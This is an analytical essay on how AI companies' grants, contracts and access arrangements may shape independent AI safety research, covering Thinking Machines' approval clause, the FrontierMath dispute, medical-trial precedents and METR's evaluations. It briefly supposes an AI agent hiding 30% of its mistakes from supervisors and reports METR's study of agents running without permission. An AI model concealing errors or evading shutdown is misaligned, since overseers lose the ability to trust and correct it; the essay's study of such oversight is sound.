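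Matias and Epps first object that the grants are too small. The median research project grant from America's National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times OpenAI's maximum. They conclude that studies on such small budgets "inevitably produce inconclusive results". That is too strong, because $100,000 is enough to interview patients or build a dataset of slang. But the criticism is fair for studies of rare and serious harms, as a calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

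Suppose that 1% of some group have a psychiatric crisis each year, and researchers want to know whether heavy chatbot use raises this to 1.5%. They would need about 7,700 heavy users and 7,700 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm. OpenAI's largest grant would then provide about $6.50 per person for recruitment, follow-up and everything else. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation on a mood questionnaire would take only about 390 people in each group, so the same grant would provide nearly $130 per person. Researchers with a grant of this size can afford the questionnaire study but not the crisis study, even if they consider the crisis study far more important.

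Matias and Epps's other main complaint is that OpenAI offered no records of how people use its products. This seems the more serious of the two, partly because outsiders can look for money from other funders but can't get these records anywhere else. The data would also let researchers do more with small grants, since a team with secure access to usage records might study hundreds of thousands of people without recruiting any. The company would have to protect users' privacy, though, and records of conversations alone wouldn't show who later went to hospital.

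The grants may also restrict what researchers can study afterwards. In their own projects, Matias and Epps found that grieving families who blame technology companies refuse to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. A researcher who accepts $5,000 could lose access to these families, who know most about the worst cases.

As an alternative, they suggest that AI companies spend 3 to 5% of their research budgets on independent safety science, an idea they credit to Alondra Nelson. The Human Genome Project set aside that share for research on the ethical, legal and social effects of genomics. A company with a $1 billion research budget would spend $30 million to $50 million a year.

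Neither OpenAI nor its grantees appear to have answered the charge directly. In January 2026 OpenAI reported more than 1,000 entries. At $100,000 each, $2 million would pay for only 20 projects. The company said it was exploring ways to expand the work. It had notified the winners but did not name them in its announcement.

OpenAI's next call partly addressed the criticism, though the company may not have had it in mind. In September 2026, *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offered $5 million for research on 13- to 17-year-olds, with grants of up to $1 million. A $1 million grant would give the hypothetical study of crises about $65 per person. OpenAI's criteria included whether a project can produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies, and the company asked applicants to disclose industry funding.

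The company didn't offer usage data this time either. It also planned to judge how well each project "complements OpenAI's internal research agenda". The call doesn't describe that agenda, so applicants have to guess whether this means filling gaps in the company's work or supporting what it already does. OpenAI may prefer research that involves ChatGPT. This could direct scrutiny at the company's own product, as its critics want, but it would also give OpenAI an early look at the results, since grantees must report on their progress in early 2027.

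### What companies and universities publish

If developers avoid studying some of the harms their products cause, their publications should differ from those of universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading American universities. With the help of an OpenAI model, the researchers identified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, then sorted them into eight categories. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

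Safety makes up a larger share of the companies' papers on generative AI (about 16%) than of the universities' (12%). But the companies' safety research increasingly concentrates on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model treats job applicants differently by race, now comes almost entirely from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords linked to risks in everyday use, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. Converting the counts to rates makes it easier to see some variation within these totals.

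| Subject | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 8 | 16 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies publish at a much lower rate than universities on medicine and misinformation, but at twice the universities' rate on accuracy. They have a commercial reason to study accuracy, because inaccurate answers annoy customers. The rates are almost the same on behaviour, where a developer might have most to fear. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted only 16 university papers and 6 company papers on behaviour, and none dealt with addiction or people forming relationships with chatbots.

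Keyword counts are crude. Only about a quarter of the medical papers were safety research, so the figure probably includes many that only apply a language model to hospital records. Much of that gap may exist because AI companies, unlike universities, generally don't have medical schools.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that directs attention to the model and away from how people use it. They think this philosophy spread through the companies and eventually reached universities. But they also trace its technical side to Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Nick Bostrom at Oxford, so at least some of the influence ran from universities to companies.

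Their data can't show how company funding affects outside researchers, because they sorted papers by where the authors worked, not by who funded them. A Stanford professor with a grant from OpenAI counts as a university author. The small gap between 4% and 6% could therefore mean that company money has little effect and both groups neglect the same difficult subjects, or that it has already drawn universities towards the companies' interests and made the two groups look alike.

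The same pattern could arise without any grants. People who care most about alignment may go to work for developers, leaving behind colleagues with other interests. University researchers may avoid studying everyday harms because they can't get the data. They may also imitate successful work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across generative AI papers, after controlling for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%. Young researchers who want citations therefore have good reason to follow the companies' research, even without company funding.

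A study to isolate the effect of money would have to compare the same researchers before and after a grant, or applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost. It would also need to consider grant size, since it may take a lot of money to move an established scientist to a new topic.

### Paying for neglected questions

Company money can also broaden a research agenda. Almost nobody in Strauss and colleagues' sample was studying how chatbots affect people's relationships, but OpenAI's call for research on teenagers lists friendship, family and the connection between AI and human relationships as priorities. The funders of the multi-agent call ask applicants to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem. If reviewers enforce that criterion, it should keep developers from using the fund to get their product research done cheaply.

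OpenAI likewise wanted its grant to the Alignment Project to support ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap", and said the fund's subjects included complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and cryptography. For the Fast Grants, by contrast, the company had put its own team's latest idea at the top of the list. In another programme, OpenAI offered $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for research on AI policy, and said that independent researchers could challenge assumptions, "including ours".

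However, research can be far from a company's technical plans without threatening its business. A theorem about whether a weak checker can verify a stronger system's answers might be extremely important, but it wouldn't help anyone sue the company. A count of the people who became delusional while using ChatGPT would be closely tied to the product and could be very expensive for OpenAI. A developer can sincerely want unconventional ideas and still be reluctant to fund that count, so its support for unconventional research is little evidence of its attitude to research that could hurt its business.

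Having someone other than the donor write the list of topics deals with part of this problem. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, months before OpenAI contributed, so OpenAI's grant can't have shaped the original topics. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the fund from the start and had more opportunity to comment on the topics, though there is no evidence that either changed anything. The topics still reflect the fund's focus on alignment. A researcher who wants to count psychiatric crises among chatbot users would have to apply elsewhere and would still need OpenAI's data.

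## What do publication, confidentiality and intellectual property clauses let a funder do?

A developer that did not help choose a study may still have a say in its publication if the researchers' contract allows it. Few of these contracts are public in AI safety. The evidence from this field is limited to the standard terms of a handful of programmes and one well-documented dispute. Counts of how often restrictive clauses occur come from medicine.

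### From notice to veto

Suppose the university group finds that a developer's agent hides 30% of its mistakes from the people supervising it. The developer, which paid for the work, dislikes the figure. The table ranks five terms the contract might contain, from weakest to strongest.

| Term | What the funder may do | Likely fate of the 30% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Read the paper shortly before release | Appears unchanged |
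| Comment | Send objections that the authors may ignore | Appears, perhaps in softer words |
| Fixed delay | Hold the paper back for a set period | Appears late |
| Removal of confidential material | Strike out its secrets | Depends on what counts as a secret |
| Approval right | Refuse publication | May never appear |

If a contract gives the developer only advance notice, the developer can prepare a reply to journalists or fix the agent before the paper comes out, and readers lose nothing. A right to comment can improve the paper, because the developer's engineers may notice that the group left a safeguard switched off. But some contracts oblige researchers to act on the funder's comments, which comes close to a veto. The developer could then insist on a definition of "mistake" that lowers the reported figure from 30% to 12%.

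After a delay of two months, an AI developer may have replaced the model studied and can truthfully reply that the finding is out of date. The same delay would hardly matter for a study of arthritis. The delay will be longer if the period restarts each time the authors revise the paper.

The effect of a right to remove confidential material depends on how the contract defines "confidential". If the term covers only documents that the developer has marked as secret, the developer can remove a description of its training methods but not the 30% figure. If it covers everything the group learned from using the agent, the 30% figure is also confidential and the developer can remove it.

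An approval right can distort the evidence even if a developer doesn't use it often. Suppose a developer funds 20 studies of its model, half of them favourable, and blocks three of the unfavourable ones. Readers then see ten favourable studies and seven unfavourable, so the favourable share rises from 50% to 59%, and nobody outside the developer knows about the missing three.

Ownership clauses cover data and methods. A funder that owns a dataset can stop other researchers from using it to check a result, even if the funder has no power over the paper. Companies may also want to influence research before there is anything to publish, as Meta did when it kept a right to approve the designs of some academic studies.

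### Thinking Machines' grant terms

Thinking Machines can stop grantees from publishing much of the work that its safety grants support. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), last updated on 24 August, requires grantees to send the company a copy of any work that "uses, incorporates or is based on any Company Materials or references us" and to get its written approval before publishing. The terms set no deadline for an answer and don't list acceptable reasons for refusal, so the company could turn a paper down because it disliked the result, or not reply at all.

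The clause probably covers almost every paper from the programme. "Company Materials" means whatever the company makes available to grantees, apparently including parts of its services, and the grant consists of credits for one of those services, Tinker. A group that used Tinker to fine-tune another company's model might argue that its results don't depend on company materials, but it would have to leave Tinker out of its description of the methods to avoid referring to the company.

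To avoid needing the company's approval, a paper would also have to leave out who supported the work. Grantees may acknowledge the programme only if the company approves both the acknowledgement and its wording. On a plain reading, naming the company as a funder also counts as a reference to it, so a researcher who follows a journal's funding disclosure rules would need approval for the whole paper.

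The approval right fits poorly with the company's suggestion that grantees estimate the worst an attacker could do with an open-weight model. A grantee who picked Inkling, one of the company's own models, would need permission to publish the estimate, while anyone without a grant could download Inkling and publish whatever they found. The approval right therefore can't keep Inkling's faults secret, but it does apply to the people the company is helping to look for them.

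Grantees also give the company a permanent, irrevocable licence to use their work for any legal purpose, including training its models. This adds fairly little for published work, because grantees must release it under an open licence, normally Creative Commons Attribution 4.0, which already lets anyone reuse it with credit. The company's licence matters more for unpublished work. The company could refuse to let a group publish a dataset of successful attacks and still train its own models to resist them, leaving other developers exposed to the same attacks.

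The licence could also spoil a safety test, because a model trained on the test's questions can do well without having the quality the test is supposed to measure. Researchers often withhold some questions for this reason. The licence would cover those questions too, although the terms don't oblige grantees to hand over work they don't plan to publish.

A grantee who publishes without approval takes a considerable risk. Thinking Machines Lab may end the participation of anyone who breaches the terms. Grantees agree in advance that any breach would cause the company "irreparable injury", which a company normally has to prove before a court will order someone to stop doing something. A judge might not accept that a critical paper does such harm, but the wording helps the company argue that it does. Disputes go to confidential arbitration, so one over a blocked paper might never become public.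 Grantees must also cover the company's legal costs if a third party sues over their work, while the company caps its own liability to them at $100.

Other parts of the terms favour researchers. The company claims no ownership of their papers or datasets and encourages them to publish finished work. It does claim ownership of "feedback" on its services, which might include a message reporting that Tinker's safeguards don't work. If a grantee takes part on behalf of an organisation, a separate agreement with the company overrides any conflicting terms. A university with a contracts office could use such an agreement to remove the approval right. Independent researchers get no equivalent provision.

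The company doesn't seem to have written the approval right with safety findings in mind. The same wording appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *Interactivity Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (June 2026), which cover a programme that isn't about safety, and was probably copied from one document to the other. But the clause has more effect in the safety programme, because researchers can't spend Tinker credits without using the company's products, whereas the interactivity grants were $100,000 in cash.

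It's too early to know how Thinking Machines Lab will use its power to approve or refuse papers. Applications closed on 25 September 2026, and projects run for up to six months with scheduled check-ins, according to the company's *Safety Research Grants*. Few grantees would have had anything to submit by early December, and there is no public record of an approval or a refusal. The check-ins mean the company will probably know a project's findings well before anyone asks it to approve the paper.

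### Funders that ask for publication

Other funders don't reserve an approval right. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) describe a programme for research "intended to be released and distributed for maximal public benefit". Applicants kept all the intellectual property in their proposals, and winners could mention the award without permission. The terms don't mention ownership of the results, which presumably stayed with the researchers or their universities. Later that year, OpenAI also expected winners of its Superalignment Fast Grants to publish.

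The cybersecurity terms did let OpenAI suspend or end the arrangement at once if someone's participation exposed "us or anyone else to risk of liability or harm". Evidence that a product is faulty arguably exposes its maker to liability, so OpenAI could have cut off money or credits to a group that was finding faults in its products. It couldn't have stopped the group from publishing what it already had. Nothing suggests that OpenAI ever cut off a group for this reason.

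OpenAI's newer grants are harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Teen development research grants* (2026), winners may have to sign a further agreement before they receive any money, and they must submit a final report to the company. Applicants will probably have to wait for that agreement to learn whether OpenAI can comment on a manuscript or hold it back.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, goes furthest towards openness. It is one of the funders of the multi-agent call, and Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* sets out what it wants from anyone who takes its money:

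- Researchers must release code under the Apache 2.0 licence, and other creative work under a Creative Commons licence, within three months of creating it.
- They may not apply for patents.
- They must make their data freely available and easy to find with a search engine, subject to privacy law.
- Their projects must comply with Google's AI Principles.

A company that wanted to hide unfavorable results would be unlikely to choose these conditions. Google could not keep a grantee's data or code to itself, and its rivals could build on the work as freely as Google could.

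The conditions still create problems for researchers. The three months run from creation, not from the end of the project, so a group on a two-year grant would have to release its tools long before it finished using them, and a better-staffed laboratory could publish first. The conditions also make no exception for dangerous material, so a group that wrote code to make trading agents collude would have to release it within three months, even if nobody had found a defence. The requirement to follow Google's principles is vague, and the conditions don't specify who decides whether a project complies.

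Applicants who refuse Google.org's conditions lose its funding, but they can keep a dataset private or apply for a patent. They can still compete for money from Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British research agency.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy with no AI product to protect, usually makes its awards as gifts and doesn't seek ownership of what grantees produce. Unless a grant agreement says otherwise, recipients keep the intellectual property under their institution's rules. This is the least restrictive of the four arrangements.

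### Fellowships and access to models

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the agreements that its fellows sign. Anthropic's March 2026 recruitment page for fellows lists a public output, such as a paper, as the goal of each project. It doesn't cover who owns the work or whether the company must approve it before release.

Anthropic reported that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. The figure would not be that high if Anthropic routinely blocked its fellows' research. Some of the other fellows may have had projects that Anthropic did not want published, but four-month research projects often fail for other reasons. Fellows also work mainly with open-source models and publicly available services, so their papers are less likely to contain company secrets and Anthropic has less reason to insist on a strict review.

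Access programmes give a company a different kind of power, but OpenAI gets little leverage from its own. Its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* offers up to $1,000 in credits for any of the company's publicly available models, and a researcher who found the conditions unacceptable could pay for the same models from another budget.

Researchers who want to study an unreleased OpenAI model can get it only from OpenAI. In December 2024 the company invited safety researchers to test forthcoming models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) restricted them to safety research and let OpenAI read their prompts and the models' answers to check that they complied. OpenAI could also withdraw access. A company with these rights can see a damaging result emerging and end the experiment before there is a paper to review. There is no sign that OpenAI used these rights in this way, and it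 has an obvious reason to watch for misuse of an untested model.

### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's contract with outside researchers concerned secrecy about the funding. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems so hard that leading models solved less than 2% of them. FrontierMath measures ability rather than safety, but people also use tests of ability to judge how dangerous models might become, and some commentators thought that contributors had taken part for that reason.

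Fortune (2025) reported that on 20 December OpenAI announced a model, o3, that scored just over 25% on Epoch AI's benchmark. The same day, Epoch AI revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. Four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

In January a contractor who had worked on the problems complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that many of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known who was paying (*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*). The mathematicians had signed non-disclosure agreements, but these covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

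*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see all of them and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for that permission before the benchmark's November announcement but got an answer only in time for the announcement of o3.

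Epoch AI has given two different accounts of the secrecy. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, first wrote on LessWrong that the contract "specifically prevented" it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu also said that some mathematicians had been told about "lab funding" without a name. Both accounts could be true if Epoch AI was allowed to mention a company but not to name it. In that case, OpenAI would be responsible for the missing name, and Epoch AI for not telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, which it admitted was a mistake.

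Under this contract, OpenAI could run its own models on the problems as often as it liked and its competitors couldn't, an advantage that didn't depend on a veto over Epoch AI's findings. One commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that repeated tests on small experimental models help a company improve much faster than a single score for a finished one. Meanwhile, the public assumed that OpenAI had never seen the test on which o3 was scored.

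OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, but there is no evidence that OpenAI broke it. Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. The 50 problems needed for that test were not yet ready. Although Besiroglu had described them as "unseen-by-OpenAI", the final arrangement would let OpenAI see the questions but not the solutions.

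Fifty problems are enough to expose a large deception but not a small one. A model that can solve 25% of such problems will usually score between about 13% and 37% on fifty of them, by chance. The test would almost certainly reveal a true ability of only 2%, but it would probably miss a rise from 18% to 25% caused by familiarity with the other 250 problems.

After the complaint, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both to the public. It also began contacting the mathematicians individually. These changes didn't affect ownership. OpenAI kept the 300 problems and commissioned a harder set. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch AI should have made openness towards its contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the agreement, which implies that it had some bargaining power it didn't use.

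### How common such clauses are in medicine

Nobody appears to have counted restrictive clauses in AI safety contracts. Medical researchers have counted them for clinical trials, because ethics committees keep the protocols, which set out how a trial will run and often who controls its results.

*Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post, summarizes a study by Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues of 44 trials that companies initiated and Danish committees approved in 1994 and 1995. In half of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 41% had weaker constraints, such as a right to review the text. Protocols from 2004 were no better, as 61% had the stricter constraints and 32% had the weaker ones. None of the published articles on the earlier trials mentioned the constraints.

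A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), covered 647 trial protocols with some industry involvement, approved between 2000 and 2003 in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement on publication, and in 393 of those, or 86%, the company could block a manuscript or at least review it. Kasenda and colleagues had meant to count vetoes and reviews separately but combined them because the protocols' wording was so ambiguous, so the 86% is not the share of trials with a veto.

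The restrictions depended heavily on who ran the trial. Of the protocols that mentioned an agreement and had a company as formal sponsor, 92% gave the company at least a right of review. The share was 26% where the researchers were the sponsors and a company only helped with money, drugs or logistics. Most AI safety grants resemble the second arrangement, since the researchers design and run the study, so the lower figure is probably the better guide, although it rests on only 39 protocols.

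The resulting articles did not mention about three-quarters of the agreements. Statements in 25 articles suggested that the authors had been free to publish as they wished, but the protocols for 18 of them contained a restriction.

Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, distinguished between types of clause more carefully. They used freedom of information requests to get the documents for 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013.

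| What the documents allowed | Share of 42 trials |
|---|---|
| Sponsor may review the text | 71% |
| Sponsor may comment, and authors may ignore it | 33% |
| Sponsor may comment, and authors must comply | 31% |
| Sponsor may delay publication | 50% |
| Authors may not publish for a set period | 52% |

Many trials had several of these clauses. Clauses that made the funder's comments binding were almost as common as clauses that let authors ignore them, so a funder whose contractual role is to "comment" may be able to require changes. Of the 32 trials that companies funded in full, 29 had explicit restrictions, compared with one of the ten that they supported only in part.

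Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiate trial contracts at American medical schools, and 107 of 122 responded. More than 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005). They disagreed much more about subtler forms of control. Half said they would let the sponsor write the first draft. Asked whether the sponsor could insert its own statistical analyses, 24% said they would allow it and 29% weren't sure.

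That 85% is hard to reconcile with the Danish protocols. The countries differ, and Gøtzsche and colleagues counted a sponsor's ownership of the data together with a veto, which Mello's survey did not. The administrators also described what they would accept, and people tend to overstate how strict their own standards are. Mello and colleagues worried that sponsors could take their trials to the most permissive schools, in which case the strict majority would protect fewer trials than it seems to.

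Control over statistical analysis was central to one of the field's worst disputes. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, tested an AIDS vaccine called Remune for the company Immune Response and got negative results. They refused to let the company put its own analysis in their paper. The company withheld some of the data, and when the researchers published anyway, in 2000, it brought a $7 million claim against the university. The dispute ended after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed its researchers to publish.

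Companies have less room to do this in most AI safety research, because researchers usually produce their own data by running models. The exceptions are studies that rely on a company's usage records.

### Review without a veto

Developers have good reasons to read some papers before the public does. A paper might describe a security flaw that criminals could exploit before the company has fixed it, or contain the exact prompts that get a model to help with a biological weapon. If the study used real conversations, it might reveal something about the people in them. Thinking Machines acknowledges in its own call that the skills for finding and fixing a flaw also help people attack systems that nobody has fixed yet.

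The company needs time to deal with a security flaw, and it needs someone to remove users' names and identifying details to protect them. Neither requires a right to approve the paper. In both cases, the paper can still report that the flaw exists and how often the attack works.

A university could therefore offer a developer a clause requiring the authors to share the manuscript 30 days before they submit it. The developer may object only to unfixed security flaws, dangerous details, personal data and secrets on a list both sides agreed at the start, and it must identify the passages concerned. It may never ask the authors to remove a finding or change a conclusion. The authors take out personal data and the listed secrets. For an unfixed flaw, they wait up to 90 days after reporting it, a common limit in security research. If the developer doesn't reply within the 30 days, they may publish.

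In the case of the agents that hide their mistakes, this clause would let the developer remove a paragraph about its unreleased training methods. The developer could not remove the 30% figure, because it is a finding, and could only publish a rebuttal.

Dangerous details are the hardest part of a publication clause to get right. A time limit on withholding them works for a flaw that the company can fix, but some information about biological weapons will be just as dangerous in 90 days. Waiting also does little for open-weight models, since a company can't recall or repair copies already downloaded. In such cases, the authors may need to withhold the method permanently. Neither side should make that decision alone, because the company could call any embarrassing experiment dangerous and the authors want to publish. At the start of the project, the two sides could name an independent expert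 who would decide which details to leave out but have no power over the conclusions.

A developer might reasonably object that 30 days is too short or that its list of secrets will change as it builds new models, but the two sides can negotiate both points. Under Thinking Machines' current terms, a university could ask for such a clause in a separate agreement. An applicant without an institution would get one only if the company changed its standard terms.

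## Does the hope of another grant change what grantees say?

Even researchers whose contracts let them publish anything may hesitate, without any instruction, to criticise a funder they hope will pay them again.

Suppose the university group studying agents that hide their mistakes has a grant from the developer of one of those agents and hopes to renew it for $300,000. The group thinks its chance of renewal is 70% after an ordinary paper and 50% after a critical one. Publishing the critical paper would then cut its expected funding by $60,000, from $210,000 to $150,000. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI safety.

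The group doesn't have to choose between publishing the finding and burying it. It could also do something in between, with equally invented chances of renewal:

| What the group does with the finding | Chance of renewal | Expected funding |
|---|---|---|
| Puts it in the title | 50% | $150,000 |
| Reports it in full but softens the abstract | 65% | $195,000 |
| Holds the paper until the funder has decided | 70% | $210,000 |

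Softening the abstract recovers three-quarters of the loss, and a reader who checked the paper against its data would still find every number correct. Holding the paper back recovers all of the loss, and outsiders would probably assume the delay was ordinary academic slowness.

The group acts on its guess about how the funder will react, which may be wrong. The developer's grants officer might welcome the critical paper, but if the group doesn't know that, it will soften the abstract anyway. A promise not to punish criticism therefore helps only if grantees believe it, and they would probably find a record of renewing critics' grants more convincing. The pressure also differs within the group, because the professor's job doesn't depend on the grant and the engineer's may.

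Other funders can offset this cost. If the same critical paper raised the group's chance of an equally large philanthropic grant from 10% to 30%, the group would lose nothing on average. This requires a second funder who likes that kind of work. The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, who said there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He meant Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy that had turned down his request for $1 million.

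### One-year gifts and single awards

Schmidt Sciences, which manages the multi-agent call, funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants. Funding after the first year is "not assured" and depends on the project's progress toward the goals in its proposal, which the team describes in an annual report, and on other factors that the funder doesn't list. If a two-year, $600,000 project were paid in equal yearly amounts, the second $300,000 would depend partly on the first year's report.

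Schmidt Sciences isn't an AI developer, so it has less reason than Google DeepMind to mind a paper that embarrasses Google. It is unclear from the call whether Google DeepMind and Google.org will also pay year by year.

The ordinary purpose of annual decisions is to stop paying for projects that aren't working. Schmidt Sciences considers the arrangement good for both sides because it can adapt to changes. It will pay several years in advance if a university must secure the whole sum before hiring a postdoctoral researcher. This exception is administrative, but it also protects independence, because a postdoc whose salary the university already holds has less to fear from an awkward result. A funder could give all grantees some of that protection by making second-year funding depend only on milestones agreed at the start.

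Thinking Machines' credits are a single award for a project of up to six months, so grantees have no second year of funding to lose by criticizing the company. They still have some incentive to be tactful, because the company may run another round and a researcher who has built tools around its service will want more credits. But tact doesn't guarantee another grant. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants don't appear to have had a second round after the company disbanded the team behind them, so being tactful wouldn't have won grantees more money from that program.

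### The Youth AI Safety Institute

The conflict is sharper when an organisation's job is to judge its funders' products, because almost any result will please or annoy a funder. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that rates films, apps and other media for families, launched one such organisation, the Youth AI Safety Institute, on 5 May 2026. The institute follows the model of car crash tests: it sets safety standards for AI that children use, tests products against them and publishes the results.

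*Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) puts the Institute's budget at $20 million a year. Its "industry-related" funders are Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. The others are mostly financiers and family foundations, and include the Walton Family Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. The published lists of funders don't give amounts, so outsiders can't tell whether the Institute would lose 5% of its budget or half of it if the AI money stopped. It could absorb a 5% loss, but would have to cut staff if it lost half.

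The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses the conflict on its website: "Some of our funders make AI products that we test." It also claims "complete editorial independence" over what it publishes. Bruce Reed, who leads the Institute and was deputy chief of staff in Joe Biden's White House, told Hendrix that the companies have no say in the tests, the results or what the Institute publishes. He added that companies already yell at Common Sense Media "all the time" about its ratings.

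The Institute's conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations from its board of advisers. A serving Anthropic executive therefore can't join the board, but one who had just left could. The policy also doesn't address the Institute's own managers, who will eventually wonder whether Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation will give again.

Geoffrey Fowler, a former Washington Post columnist and the Institute's first new employee, wrote that the funders "get no say over what we publish" and that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the Post had never affected his criticism of Amazon. In response, Gruber (2026), who writes a widely read technology blog, wished the Institute luck but was "skeptical about the foxes funding the henhouse inspectors". Fowler fairly answers the concern that companies will edit the reports, but his answer is weaker on renewal,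 because the hope of another grant could affect what the Institute publishes even if the companies have no say.

Hendrix raised a related objection, that government safety institutes also work with industry but usually rely less on its money. Reed replied that it would be great if government did this work, but the current American government was "not in the mood".

Some evidence comes from the parent organisation, Common Sense Media, which had already published assessments that found risks to teenagers in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI when it announced the funding. Hendrix listed Common Sense Media's ratings as they stood on 21 May, about two weeks after the launch. The last row of the table comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute's list of its latest evaluations.

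| Product | Rating | Is the maker, or its foundation, a listed funder? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Moderate risk | Yes |
| ChatGPT-5 | High risk | Yes |
| Gemini for schools | High risk | No |
| Grok | Unacceptable risk | No |
| Google Search's AI features | Unacceptable risk | No |

The two funders' products did better on average than the others, but the money probably doesn't explain this. Common Sense Media had assessed ChatGPT and Claude before it announced the funding, so the gifts could have softened those assessments only if the companies were already discussing the gifts. The OpenAI Foundation also gave despite ChatGPT's poor rating. The ratings may instead have influenced the funding, since a company may be more willing to fund a critic that has treated it fairly gently, and Anthropic could see its "moderate" rating that way.

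The harsh rating of Google Search shows that the Institute is willing to criticise a large company, but Google isn't a listed funder. A better test of donor influence will be to compare the Institute's ratings of new versions of ChatGPT and Claude, made after the money arrived, with its ratings of similar products from companies that don't fund it.

### METR takes no money but needs access

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, has stricter rules. It is funded mainly by donations, has a small contract with the European AI Office and has not accepted funding from AI companies. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that it takes no payment for its evaluations. METR also cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, according to its *Why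 donate?*.

The rules make it harder to fund work that is already expensive. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has explained that METR competes with AI companies for staff.

METR accepts "significant free tokens" from developers, which are credits for running their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. Free tokens do save METR money, but METR can't pay salaries with them, and supplying them costs a developer less than the list price. They therefore give a developer less leverage over METR than the same sum in cash would.

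METR depends on developers much more for access. It lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, and it worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. METR can buy access to a released American model like any other customer, but only the developer can show it an unreleased model or the company's internal records.

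A charity worried about one donor can find others, but only Anthropic can give METR inside access to the company. An evaluator that loses access also can't do its evaluation, whereas a group that loses a grant can still finish its paper more slowly.

METR has described how this affects its own work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR investigated whether AI agents inside the companies could start running on their own without permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation hard to shut down.

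The companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier agreements under which METR submitted some evaluations for approval. But they could remove private information about themselves, and until they approved the information METR would use, they could withdraw without readers ever knowing.

METR acknowledged that its need for "strong working relationships" with the companies had influenced its decision to offer the silent exit, as well as smaller judgements such as how hard to resist redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, but it stands by its conclusions.

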